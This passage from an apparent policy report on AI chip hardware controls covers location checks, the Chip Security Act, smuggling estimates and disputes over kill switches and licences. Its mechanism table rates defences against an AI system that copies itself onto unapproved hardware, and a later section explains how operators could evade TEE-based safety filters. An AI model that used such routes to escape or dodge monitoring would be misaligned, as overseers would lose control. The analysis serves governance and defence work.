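| Enforcement | Suspending a customer or withdrawing a model | Currently deployable | Inadequate |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms can be deployed now. Attestation is not one of them because none of the four companies offered it through its inference service, although cloud companies already rented out the hardware. Ansari considers offering it a product decision that needs no new research, and calls it the easiest single change that would improve the table.

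An attestation report also needs an independent party to check it. Ansari rates attestation as a central tool for agreements between countries, which could set up a shared verifier, but as unworkable under industry self-regulation, where companies would be checking themselves. Attestation could become workable under self-regulation if a consortium used accredited outside laboratories.

### Why so many mechanisms are ready but none is adequate

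The readiness rating depends on whether a company already uses the technology, often for billing or to prevent abuse. The adequacy rating depends on whether the mechanism would work against a particular adversary. Ansari rates all twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary (four roles, each at three levels of capability). The counts below come from the full matrix.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
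|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, who trains the model | 1 adequate, 4 partial | 0 adequate, 5 partial | 0 adequate, 0 partial |
| Deployer, who runs it for users | 9 adequate, 7 partial | 2 adequate, 10 partial | 0 adequate, 3 partial |
| User, who sends prompts | 13 adequate, 2 partial | 6 adequate, 9 partial | 3 adequate, 10 partial |
| Fine-tuner, who modifies it | 1 adequate, 8 partial | 2 adequate, 7 partial | 1 adequate, 3 partial |

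The low scores against developers mostly reflect scope, since three-quarters of those ratings are "not applicable". The zero against state-level deployers is a real failure, because most of the mechanisms run on a provider's platform and a state can run the model on its own machines instead. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic limited customers on its lowest paid tier to 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier to 4,000. Those limits have no effect on a government running its own copy of a model in its own data centre.

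Ansari still gives rate limits a partial rating because, Ansari argues, a state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous for a state with large data centres. Ansari also gives attestation only a partial rating, because a state might compromise the manufacturer's keys and because providers don't yet offer attestation for inference. Even if the keys were secure and providers did offer it, the state could still do forbidden work on a server from which nobody had requested attestation.

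The individual ratings are less certain than the overall pattern. Ansari assigned all of them, and a second engineer independently re-rated the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random. The two agreed on five. The second engineer rated the other two, signed tool requests and written reasoning, one step less ready, which would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen.

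Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, and equals 1 when they agree completely. Here it was 0.74 when small disagreements count less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements count equally. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

Nobody re-rated the adversary matrix, and some of its ratings are hard to explain. Attestation is rated "partial" against a low-capability deployer but "adequate" against a medium-capability one, although the stronger adversary should be able to do everything the weaker one can. Reports of capability tests are rated "adequate" against even the most capable fine-tuners, but Ansari marks this rating for reconsideration because a fine-tuner could skip the test. The vendor evidence came from keyword searches, including a search of one Amazon guide of about 4,800 pages. None of this affects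 the main finding about states, which follows from their ability to avoid the platforms altogether.

### What each mechanism does against each adversary

The next table again covers the five adversaries that most of the designs address, assuming that the hardware works perfectly and that the mechanism is present on the machine it is meant to control.

| Adversary | Key release after attestation | Operating licence for each chip | A person's approval of each session |
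|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with encrypted weights | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Chip smuggler | Misses | Stops when the licence runs out | Misses |
| Dishonest insider | Stops a technician, but not someone who controls the release policy | Misses | Slows, if two people must approve |
| AI system that copies itself | Stops protected copies on unapproved machines | Misses | Slows |
| State that breaks an agreement | Misses | Stops only if others control the licences | Misses |

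Attestation can show that a server is running a model, but not that the same model isn't running somewhere else. A thief who finds a readable copy of the weights can use it without key release, a licence for stolen chips or anybody's approval, and the owner cannot prove that no such copy exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and that verifying that every copy is gone is an unsolved problem.

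Key release doesn't affect a smuggler who runs a freely available model, but location checks can help find the chips. In the version closest to use, trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a distant chip can't answer quickly enough to appear close. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The servers would show roughly where a chip was, but not what it was running.

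An insider does not need to defeat a chip licence, because the employer's chips already have one. Requiring two people to approve each session does not help when the insider's job includes using the model, since the misuse can happen inside a session that both people had good reason to approve. Account records might identify the insider afterwards.

While an AI system waits for a person to approve a new session, it can still use the tools in its current one. If a readable copy of the system reaches ordinary hardware, none of the three mechanisms covers that copy. Barnett cites a RAND study of last-resort measures against an AI system that had spread this way, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown, and warns that even these might fail.

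A state can hold the keys to its own models and order its own officials to approve sessions. A licence restrains the state only if other countries must sign it and the state has too few chips of its own that run without the licence check.

### Machines outside the scheme

Controls built into new chips don't cover chips already in use, most consumer hardware, or products from makers who don't take part. In the April survey, Ansari uses CNAS's estimates of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The leverage to require them depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, a concentration that ends between about 2032 and 2036 in Ansari's illustration. The sources Ansari reviews disagree about how soon Chinese manufacturers could catch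 up. One puts them generations behind in important equipment, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching recent Western designs.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make these gaps more important. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and would fit in the memory of four B300s. Smaller models need much less. Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models.

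The computing needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 GPUs today would need about 370 in three years. Gomes reports that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Some networks split a single request among many people's computers.

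Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards services that nobody monitors. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. Gomes would let the models' weights circulate and put safeguards in the hardware. But home computers would be covered only if their chips had the safeguards too.

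The main reply is that the largest workloads still need data-centre chips. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. If a model has to reason at great length to show dangerous abilities, only large clusters could supply the computing power. A service with millions of users also needs large clusters. Gomes cites figures that put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and roughly 15% in China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of it.

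This reply is stronger for harms that require a lot of computing. Controls on data centres could cover most of the computing needed to run thousands of agents for months. They offer little protection when one copy of a model could cause the harm by answering a few questions, because a few uncontrolled chips would be enough to run it. Barnett therefore thinks it is much easier to prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain it afterwards, since containment would require finding and monitoring even the small clusters able to run it.

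## Laws and bills that would require hardware controls

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was the US measure closest to imposing technical requirements on AI chips. The bill, which targets smuggling, would require a way to check whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination, but it would not control what those chips run.

### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025, with the Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the original bill would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as export certificates or regular check-ins with a server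 to verify their location. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

A draft of the bill published by the House Rules Committee also suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presents the bill as a way to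 keep exported chips from the Chinese military.

Its supporters then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga offered the text as an amendment in June. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* a move to include it with two other export-control bills, over China's objections. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill.

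Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, but as of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it.

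The other two bills regulate trade. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment.

### What the bill would require of a chip

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) shows the likely content of the law, although the final version may differ. It covers advanced data-centre AI chips and computers that contain them, but not ordinary processors, network switches or any chip inside the United States.

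The requirement applies when a product is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that is already abroad and stays with the same user apparently falls outside it. The US Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. The amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

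- Inspectors could visit the approved site periodically to audit the chips or take an inventory.
- A company with headquarters in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, could periodically confirm that all its chips are accounted for. A US company would have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.
- A trusted server could estimate a chip's location from the time the chip takes to answer a signal.
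- Commerce could accept any other mechanism that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The amendment calls the company's confirmation an "attestation", but it is a statement by an organisation, not a report signed by hardware. A company could satisfy the first two options without changing anything on the chip. Commerce would choose which mechanisms to require and could vary the rules by region and company.

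*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic inspections need not be random. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. Rehman, who supports a treaty to pause AI and claims no legal expertise, recommends random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

If a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location, the chip would keep working. After allowing reasonable time to repair the mechanism, Commerce could require a report to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. The report could also cover evidence of tampering. BIS would then have to investigate, so in CNAS's terms for chip controls, this is verification rather than an operating licence.

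Commerce could also keep a record of each exported product's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

The amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes an earlier version of the kill-switch clause as a prohibition. Read literally, the clause is weaker than that. The Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't stop Commerce from using another legal power to do so.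 A separate clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers.

Commerce could waive the requirements altogether. It would first have to find that the requirements unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not subject to them. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

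### The deadlines

The table shows when each step would fall due if the June text became law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required for exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
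| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Any requirement to adopt the stronger mechanisms from that study | 2 years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

The May 2025 bill set shorter deadlines than the March 2026 version. Rehman notes that it gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms and one year to finish studying stronger ones. It also obliged Commerce to require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the March 2026 version only permits Commerce to do so.

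The June amendment loosened the March version further. Commerce would have to require verification only to the extent consistent with its own recommendations to Congress, rather than "to the maximum extent practicable". It could also leave out the duty to report suspicious chips, because the June text says the final rule "may include" that duty, where the March text said "includes". Commerce would therefore have a great deal of influence over how strict the law would be.

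### How a server can locate a chip by timing its reply

Of the permitted mechanisms, only the timed signal, known as ping-based location verification, depends on the chip itself. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that the server can verify which chip answered.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. Because the signal has to reach the chip and return, the chip can be at most about 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. China's nearest province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China.

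Real signals travel through glass fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, follow indirect routes and wait at network equipment. These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. If the same reply took 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 3,000 kilometres, and the chip could be in China, or in Malaysia on a congested network. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate. Landmarks close to the data centres make fast replies more likely.

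*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that software alone could verify chips' locations fairly cheaply in the near future. IAPS compares the method with satellite positioning, which is far more precise but easier to falsify. Export enforcers can accept the lower precision because they usually need to know only which country a chip is in.

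AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that the chips already have the hardware to communicate, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update. Even if the system were not fully secure, the article says, it would give BIS an early signal to help it choose its targets. BIS needs this help because its resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, are extremely constrained.

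The timing shows only the location of the device that holds the key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, after which a reply would no longer prove the chip's location. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

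### CSET's comparison of location checks

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of location checks in October 2026. Feldgoise explained it to Tavenner. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and compared five categories:

| Category | Meets all four criteria? |
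|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes |
| Mail-in inspections | No |
| Video inspections | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |
| Geolocation | Only the ping-based kind; methods that use satellites or a chip's network connections do not |

None of the methods that failed were secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, which for now means inspections or pings.

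This is stricter than the Chip Security Act, which would also let Commerce accept a company's own confirmation. The five categories do not include such confirmations, but a company might well prepare one with inventory tools, which failed. Faisal reports that, even without a law, NVIDIA will require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

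The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET's *Export Controls* summarises the recommendation as a ping-based system supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

The comparison of detection is strong because it held in every scenario the researchers tried, but it doesn't predict how much smuggling would stop. Location checks would force smugglers to spend money to get around them. Feldgoise expects this to deter some smuggling but calls the exact amount unknowable. He also acknowledges that pings have serious limitations, and considers inspections especially useful for following up on suspicious results.

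### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner does not name the source of the estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but mentions statistical models by researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS. Such models depend on assumptions about how much smuggling remains hidden.

The estimated total depends mostly on the share of smuggling assumed to be hidden. For example, if the known schemes involved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling hidden and 500,000 with nine-tenths hidden. Feldgoise uses the same two proportions to illustrate the uncertainty.

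Trade records provide a separate check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that the gap fits a pattern of smuggling. At an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 80,000 chips, less than a fifth of the larger estimate. The two figures are compatible because Malaysia is only one route. But countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third country.

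*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace other routes, including purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia and a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already examining. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Senators also pressed him on the number of chips, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

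Chip smuggling is almost certainly large in scale, but the evidence can't support a precise total. Even a perfect location check on new exports would not affect the chips that have already arrived.

### Remote access, shutdown orders and licences

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country. Haslam (2026) reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that BIS issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict this. It is an interim final rule, which a US agency can put into effect before considering public comments and can revise later. Unlike the bills, it didn't need a vote in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would address the same workaround by statute.

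The rule concerns who may use an AI server remotely. A cloud company can check its customers' identities and refuse service without new hardware. That check depends on the company's honesty and its ability to recognise a customer hiding behind another firm.

A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a model to be slowed or completely shut down if it cost $100 million or more to train. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

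A company that runs its own model could obey such an order in software, by withdrawing the service, but this would not stop a copy that a thief was running elsewhere. Under the bill, a model may run until the government objects, whereas the off-switches that Petrie proposes would stop the chips unless somebody kept giving permission.

The $100 million threshold would also exclude increasingly capable models over time. If training costs fell by two-thirds each year, in line with the slowest decline in computing needs that Barnett cites, a developer could match a $100 million model a year later for about $33 million, and the bill would not cover the new model.

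Foster, the co-lead on the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in an interview that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

### Why none of these is a rule about workloads

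IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes three things a government might verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. The Chip Security Act addresses location, and the remote-access rule addresses who is using the chip. A requirement that servers run only approved work would address what the chip is used for.

Suppose a company in Malaysia lawfully buys 1,000 accelerators, keeps them in the building it declared, and rents them to a customer who runs a stolen model. The table shows how each US measure would affect that customer.

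| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it controls | Effect on the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | In force since 2022 | Which countries may receive the chips | None, because the sale was lawful |
| BIS remote-access rule | Issued in November 2026 | Remote use of AI servers by Chinese firms | None, unless the customer is a Chinese firm |
| Chip Security Act | Awaiting passage in the defence bill | Whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination | None, because the chips are in the right place |
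| Shutdown bill | Proposed in July 2026 | Models that cost at least $100 million to train | Possible, if officials discover the copy and can enforce an order in Malaysia |
| Foster's licensing bill | Planned for 2027 | Permission to operate an advanced GPU | Probably none, if the licence covers the chip and not its work |

None of these measures would require the server to check whether it was allowed to run the model, and none would require hardware attestation of the software, key release or a person's approval of each session. The measures leave each company to decide whether to adopt those controls to protect its own weights.

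Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce could later require stronger mechanisms that it had studied and found appropriate. In its study, it must consider methods that prevent tampering and may consider others that prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. In an anti-smuggling bill, "unauthorized use" most naturally means use by someone who should not have the chip. A broader reading might include forbidden workloads, but a mechanism that blocked them would be hard to reconcile with the clause on mechanisms that hinder functionality. Any such requirement would apply only to exported chips, so it would not restrict what operators run on inference servers in the United States.

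These findings apply only to the United States. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of training computation to identify models that may pose systemic risk, but that threshold doesn't show whether other European rules impose duties on inference servers. British and Chinese law would each require separate analysis.

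## The arguments for and against a mandate

The public dispute over hardware controls is mostly about the Chip Security Act, and therefore about checking where exported chips are. But the fiercest objections are to a power to switch chips off, and the most ambitious hopes are for rules about what a server may run. An argument that works against one kind of control can fail against another. The case against kill switches barely applies to location checks, because they can't stop a chip. Similarly, proof that location checks work is little evidence that a chip could enforce an operating licence.

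Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA earns the same from a chip whoever ends up with it. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the Gain AI Act, an export-control measure, from the defence bill, and Faisal reports Senator Jim Banks's claim that the effort cost $5 million. In May 2025 NVIDIA's Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, but in December 2026 he told senators that it was happening. On the other side, firms that sell confidential computing or location checks would gain customers from a mandate, and some researchers who call for public funding work on the designs it would pay for.

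### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him otherwise. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November 2026, he recalled them responding to private discussion of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". But *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also quotes his admission that "they never put anything in writing", and NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's questions. A sponsor's recollection of private talks is weak evidence on its own.

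Foster said in May 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and largely built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to two Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites working prototypes on H100 chips and NVIDIA's own statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that its Fleet Intelligence software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

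With that many GPUs covered, it is hard to argue that basic location reporting is infeasible. A better objection is that it is untested against smugglers, who want the check to give the wrong answer. Alphabet and most companies that install Fleet Intelligence want to know where their chips are. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that its software could indicate which country a chip was in but, according to Newsroom America, would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

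Trade associations also want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. Still, some problems appear only at scale and would not show up in a prototype. Suppose a million compliant exported chips are each checked once a week, and congestion or maintenance makes 0.1% of the checks fail. BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a week, and it already has few people to investigate real ones.

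The bill leaves room to deal with this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that on-site audits could replace signals at data centres with no internet connection. The March version, as quoted by Rehman, also limited Commerce to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so Commerce could not have demanded a method that didn't work. Commerce could also begin with a few countries and expand as the error rate became known.

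None of this applies to chips that cannot run without permission. Since 2025, Foster has wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, but the experts who agreed with him were discussing tracking. Petrie's short timetable applies only to a licence check in firmware, and nobody has built the stronger version.

A trial could settle the argument about location checks. It would need several thousand exported chips in ordinary use, an independent team allowed to move some of them and disguise the move, and published counts of false alarms and of moved chips that the checks missed. NVIDIA could also state in writing whether Foster's account is accurate. Operating licences lack more basic evidence, namely a demonstration that a data-centre accelerator reliably stops when its licence runs out and that its owner can't restart it.

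### Whether built-in controls help attackers

NVIDIA argues on security grounds against kill switches, which are controls that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge or consent. Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Engineers try to protect a system in layers so that no single failure can bring it down, but a kill switch creates a single point of failure, because anyone who gains control of it can stop every chip it covers. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI servers. Reber adds that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, and that governments and industry worked together to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in processors.

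Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications, but the government could read them using keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber also rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use it. He instead compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

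Clipper is a poor comparison for location checks. Clipper gave the government access to what people said, while a timed signal reveals roughly where a chip is and doesn't let anyone read the chip's data or shut it down. Location checks add firmware code that could contain a flaw, but so does any firmware feature. The Chip Security Act also covers only data-centre AI chips, so it would mostly not apply to medical scanners and cars.

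Operating licences are a closer match, but they differ from the switch Reber describes because a chip that is off by default has no remote stop command for a hacker to steal. Someone who stole the signing key could use it to license smuggled chips but not to stop lawful ones. An attacker could stop lawful chips only by interrupting the supply of licences, for example by disabling the service that issues them, so that service replaces the chip as the single point of failure. Lawful chips would stop sooner if licences were short.

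Even without a mandate, NVIDIA's customers depend on a single company's signing keys. NVIDIA has also restricted what owners can do with their hardware, by limiting cryptocurrency mining in 2021. That limit was fixed in advance and gave nobody remote control, so it is a precedent for restricting a workload but not for a kill switch.

Advocates answer the charge of secrecy by proposing designs that anyone can inspect. An essay published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that "building securely means building openly" and proposes that outside researchers search the design for backdoors before any company uses it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for the security components of chips, and notes that some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use open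 designs. But factories and supply chains remain opaque, so a buyer cannot confirm that a chip matches its published design.

An open design can also contain mistakes. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's protections since September 2025, even though both companies had strong reasons to get them right. The IFP essay therefore recommends hardware that can receive security updates after sale. The update system then needs defending too, because an attacker who controls it can change the rules the hardware enforces.

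On balance, Reber's argument is strong against a remote kill switch, fairly strong against short operating licences, and weak against location checks. A public attempt to break a finished design could test the argument better than further comparisons with the Clipper Chip, provided the attackers could examine the licensing service as well as the chip. If the scheme then went into operation, its records would show how many lawful chips it stopped by mistake for each illegal one it stopped.

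### Who would hold the power to stop a chip

Even a licensing system that worked perfectly could be misused. If a US regulator issued weekly licences to chips around the world, it could shut down another country's AI services during a trade dispute by not renewing the licences there. At home, officials could delay the licences of a company they disliked and claim the delay was administrative. Because each licence lasts only a week, the company's servers would stop long before a court could hear its case.

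Decisions about AI chips are already close to personal politics. Huang testified that President Trump telephoned him twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure NVIDIA's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Trump had earlier suggested publicly that Apple's Tim Cook replace Huang. None of this shows that anyone misused export powers, but a licensing office would belong to the same administration and would decide which of NVIDIA's customers could keep their machines running.

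Governments can already refuse an export licence or order a cloud company to drop a customer, so supporters of controls can reply that much of this power exists now. But an operating licence would reach further, because it would apply after the sale, in other countries, and without anyone there having to cooperate. An export ban does not affect chips a customer already owns.

Without a mandate, companies hold some of this power. NVIDIA decides which customers must install Fleet Intelligence, and a customer that objects has no public hearing or right of appeal. A law can at least set out the grounds for such decisions and let courts review them.

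Dividing the power among several signers, as Petrie and Buterin propose, would make it harder for one government to act alone. But it would do nothing if the signers agreed, and those from allied governments might well agree to cut off a rival.

A power to decide what chips may run is more open to abuse than a power to decide where they may go. An authority that approves models has to judge their content, and it could refuse a model for giving unwelcome answers to political questions. Open-weight models would be especially exposed, because often nobody has the money or the legal duty to apply for their approval. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate and help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. He sells the chips these models run on, but the argument doesn't depend on his commercial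 interest.

Gloria Z suggests that outside auditors could also use attestation to verify that a state is not misusing AI for surveillance. However, the state would have to allow the audit, and the states people worry about most are the least likely to agree.

Laboratory tests cannot settle whether officials would abuse the power to refuse authorisation, but the wording of a particular bill would help, especially on who signs, on what grounds they may refuse, how quickly an owner can appeal, and whether the chip keeps running during the appeal. The history of export licences, which already depend on official permission, would be better evidence. A careful study could count how often governments have used these licences as leverage in negotiations and how often courts have reversed a refusal. Officials would probably abuse operating licences at least as often.

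### Whether a server can enforce rules without exposing conversations

Monitoring AI for misuse normally means that a person or a company's software reads what users write. Gloria Z argues that TEEs offer a way to avoid this, because an auditor can check the process instead of the conversations.

The protected program would include a safety filter and an access check as well as the model, and an auditor could use attestation to confirm that every prompt had to pass through the filter and the check. Anything the filter flagged would go to a second protected system for a decision. A user could prove that they were old enough, or had the right permission, with a zero-knowledge proof that revealed nothing else about them. The server could also publish a log summarising how much computing it had done, which nobody could edit without being detected.

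Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run services in which the user's device performs a similar check for privacy. On this view, a government would add a list of rules to a system that companies have built because customers want it, rather than force a wholly new one on the industry.

Most of the weaknesses Gloria Z identifies lie outside the measured program. A measurement has to cover every setting that affects the program's behaviour. Otherwise, an operator could leave the filter in place but turn it off through an unmeasured setting, and the hash would still match. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system, it found that incomplete measurements were a major source of vulnerabilities. The timing and volume of traffic can also reveal things about users even if nobody reads what they write.

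A more serious problem is that the operator can start a second virtual machine without a filter. Each protected machine is isolated from the others, so the compliant one can't detect it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden GPUs together perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and would take a little under four months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit on training in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the same 100 GPUs are enough for twelve servers with eight GPUs each, all of which could run a large unfiltered model from the first day.

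The auditor also has to trust the chip makers and their keys. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that hardware is difficult to audit. Both Gloria Z and Cankaya doubt that rival states would rely on vendors from one country.

Even if all of this worked, the privacy would be limited, because a TEE can stop the operator from reading a conversation but doesn't limit what the filter searches for. The authority that requires a filter for bioweapons could later require one for criticism of the government, and attestation would confirm that the new filter was running correctly. A public log would let outsiders notice the change, unless the company kept the filter's contents private to stop criminals from learning to evade it.

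The claim holds for a server that is part of the scheme, with hardware that behaves as specified and a complete measurement, but not yet for a whole data centre. Researchers have tested protocols like these on a small model inside a processor's TEE. A convincing test would use a leading model in a service with real customers, and independent attackers would try to disable the filter without changing the measurement and to hide a second workload. Researchers would also have to report how much misuse the filter missed and how many innocent conversations it sent for review.

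### Effects on trade

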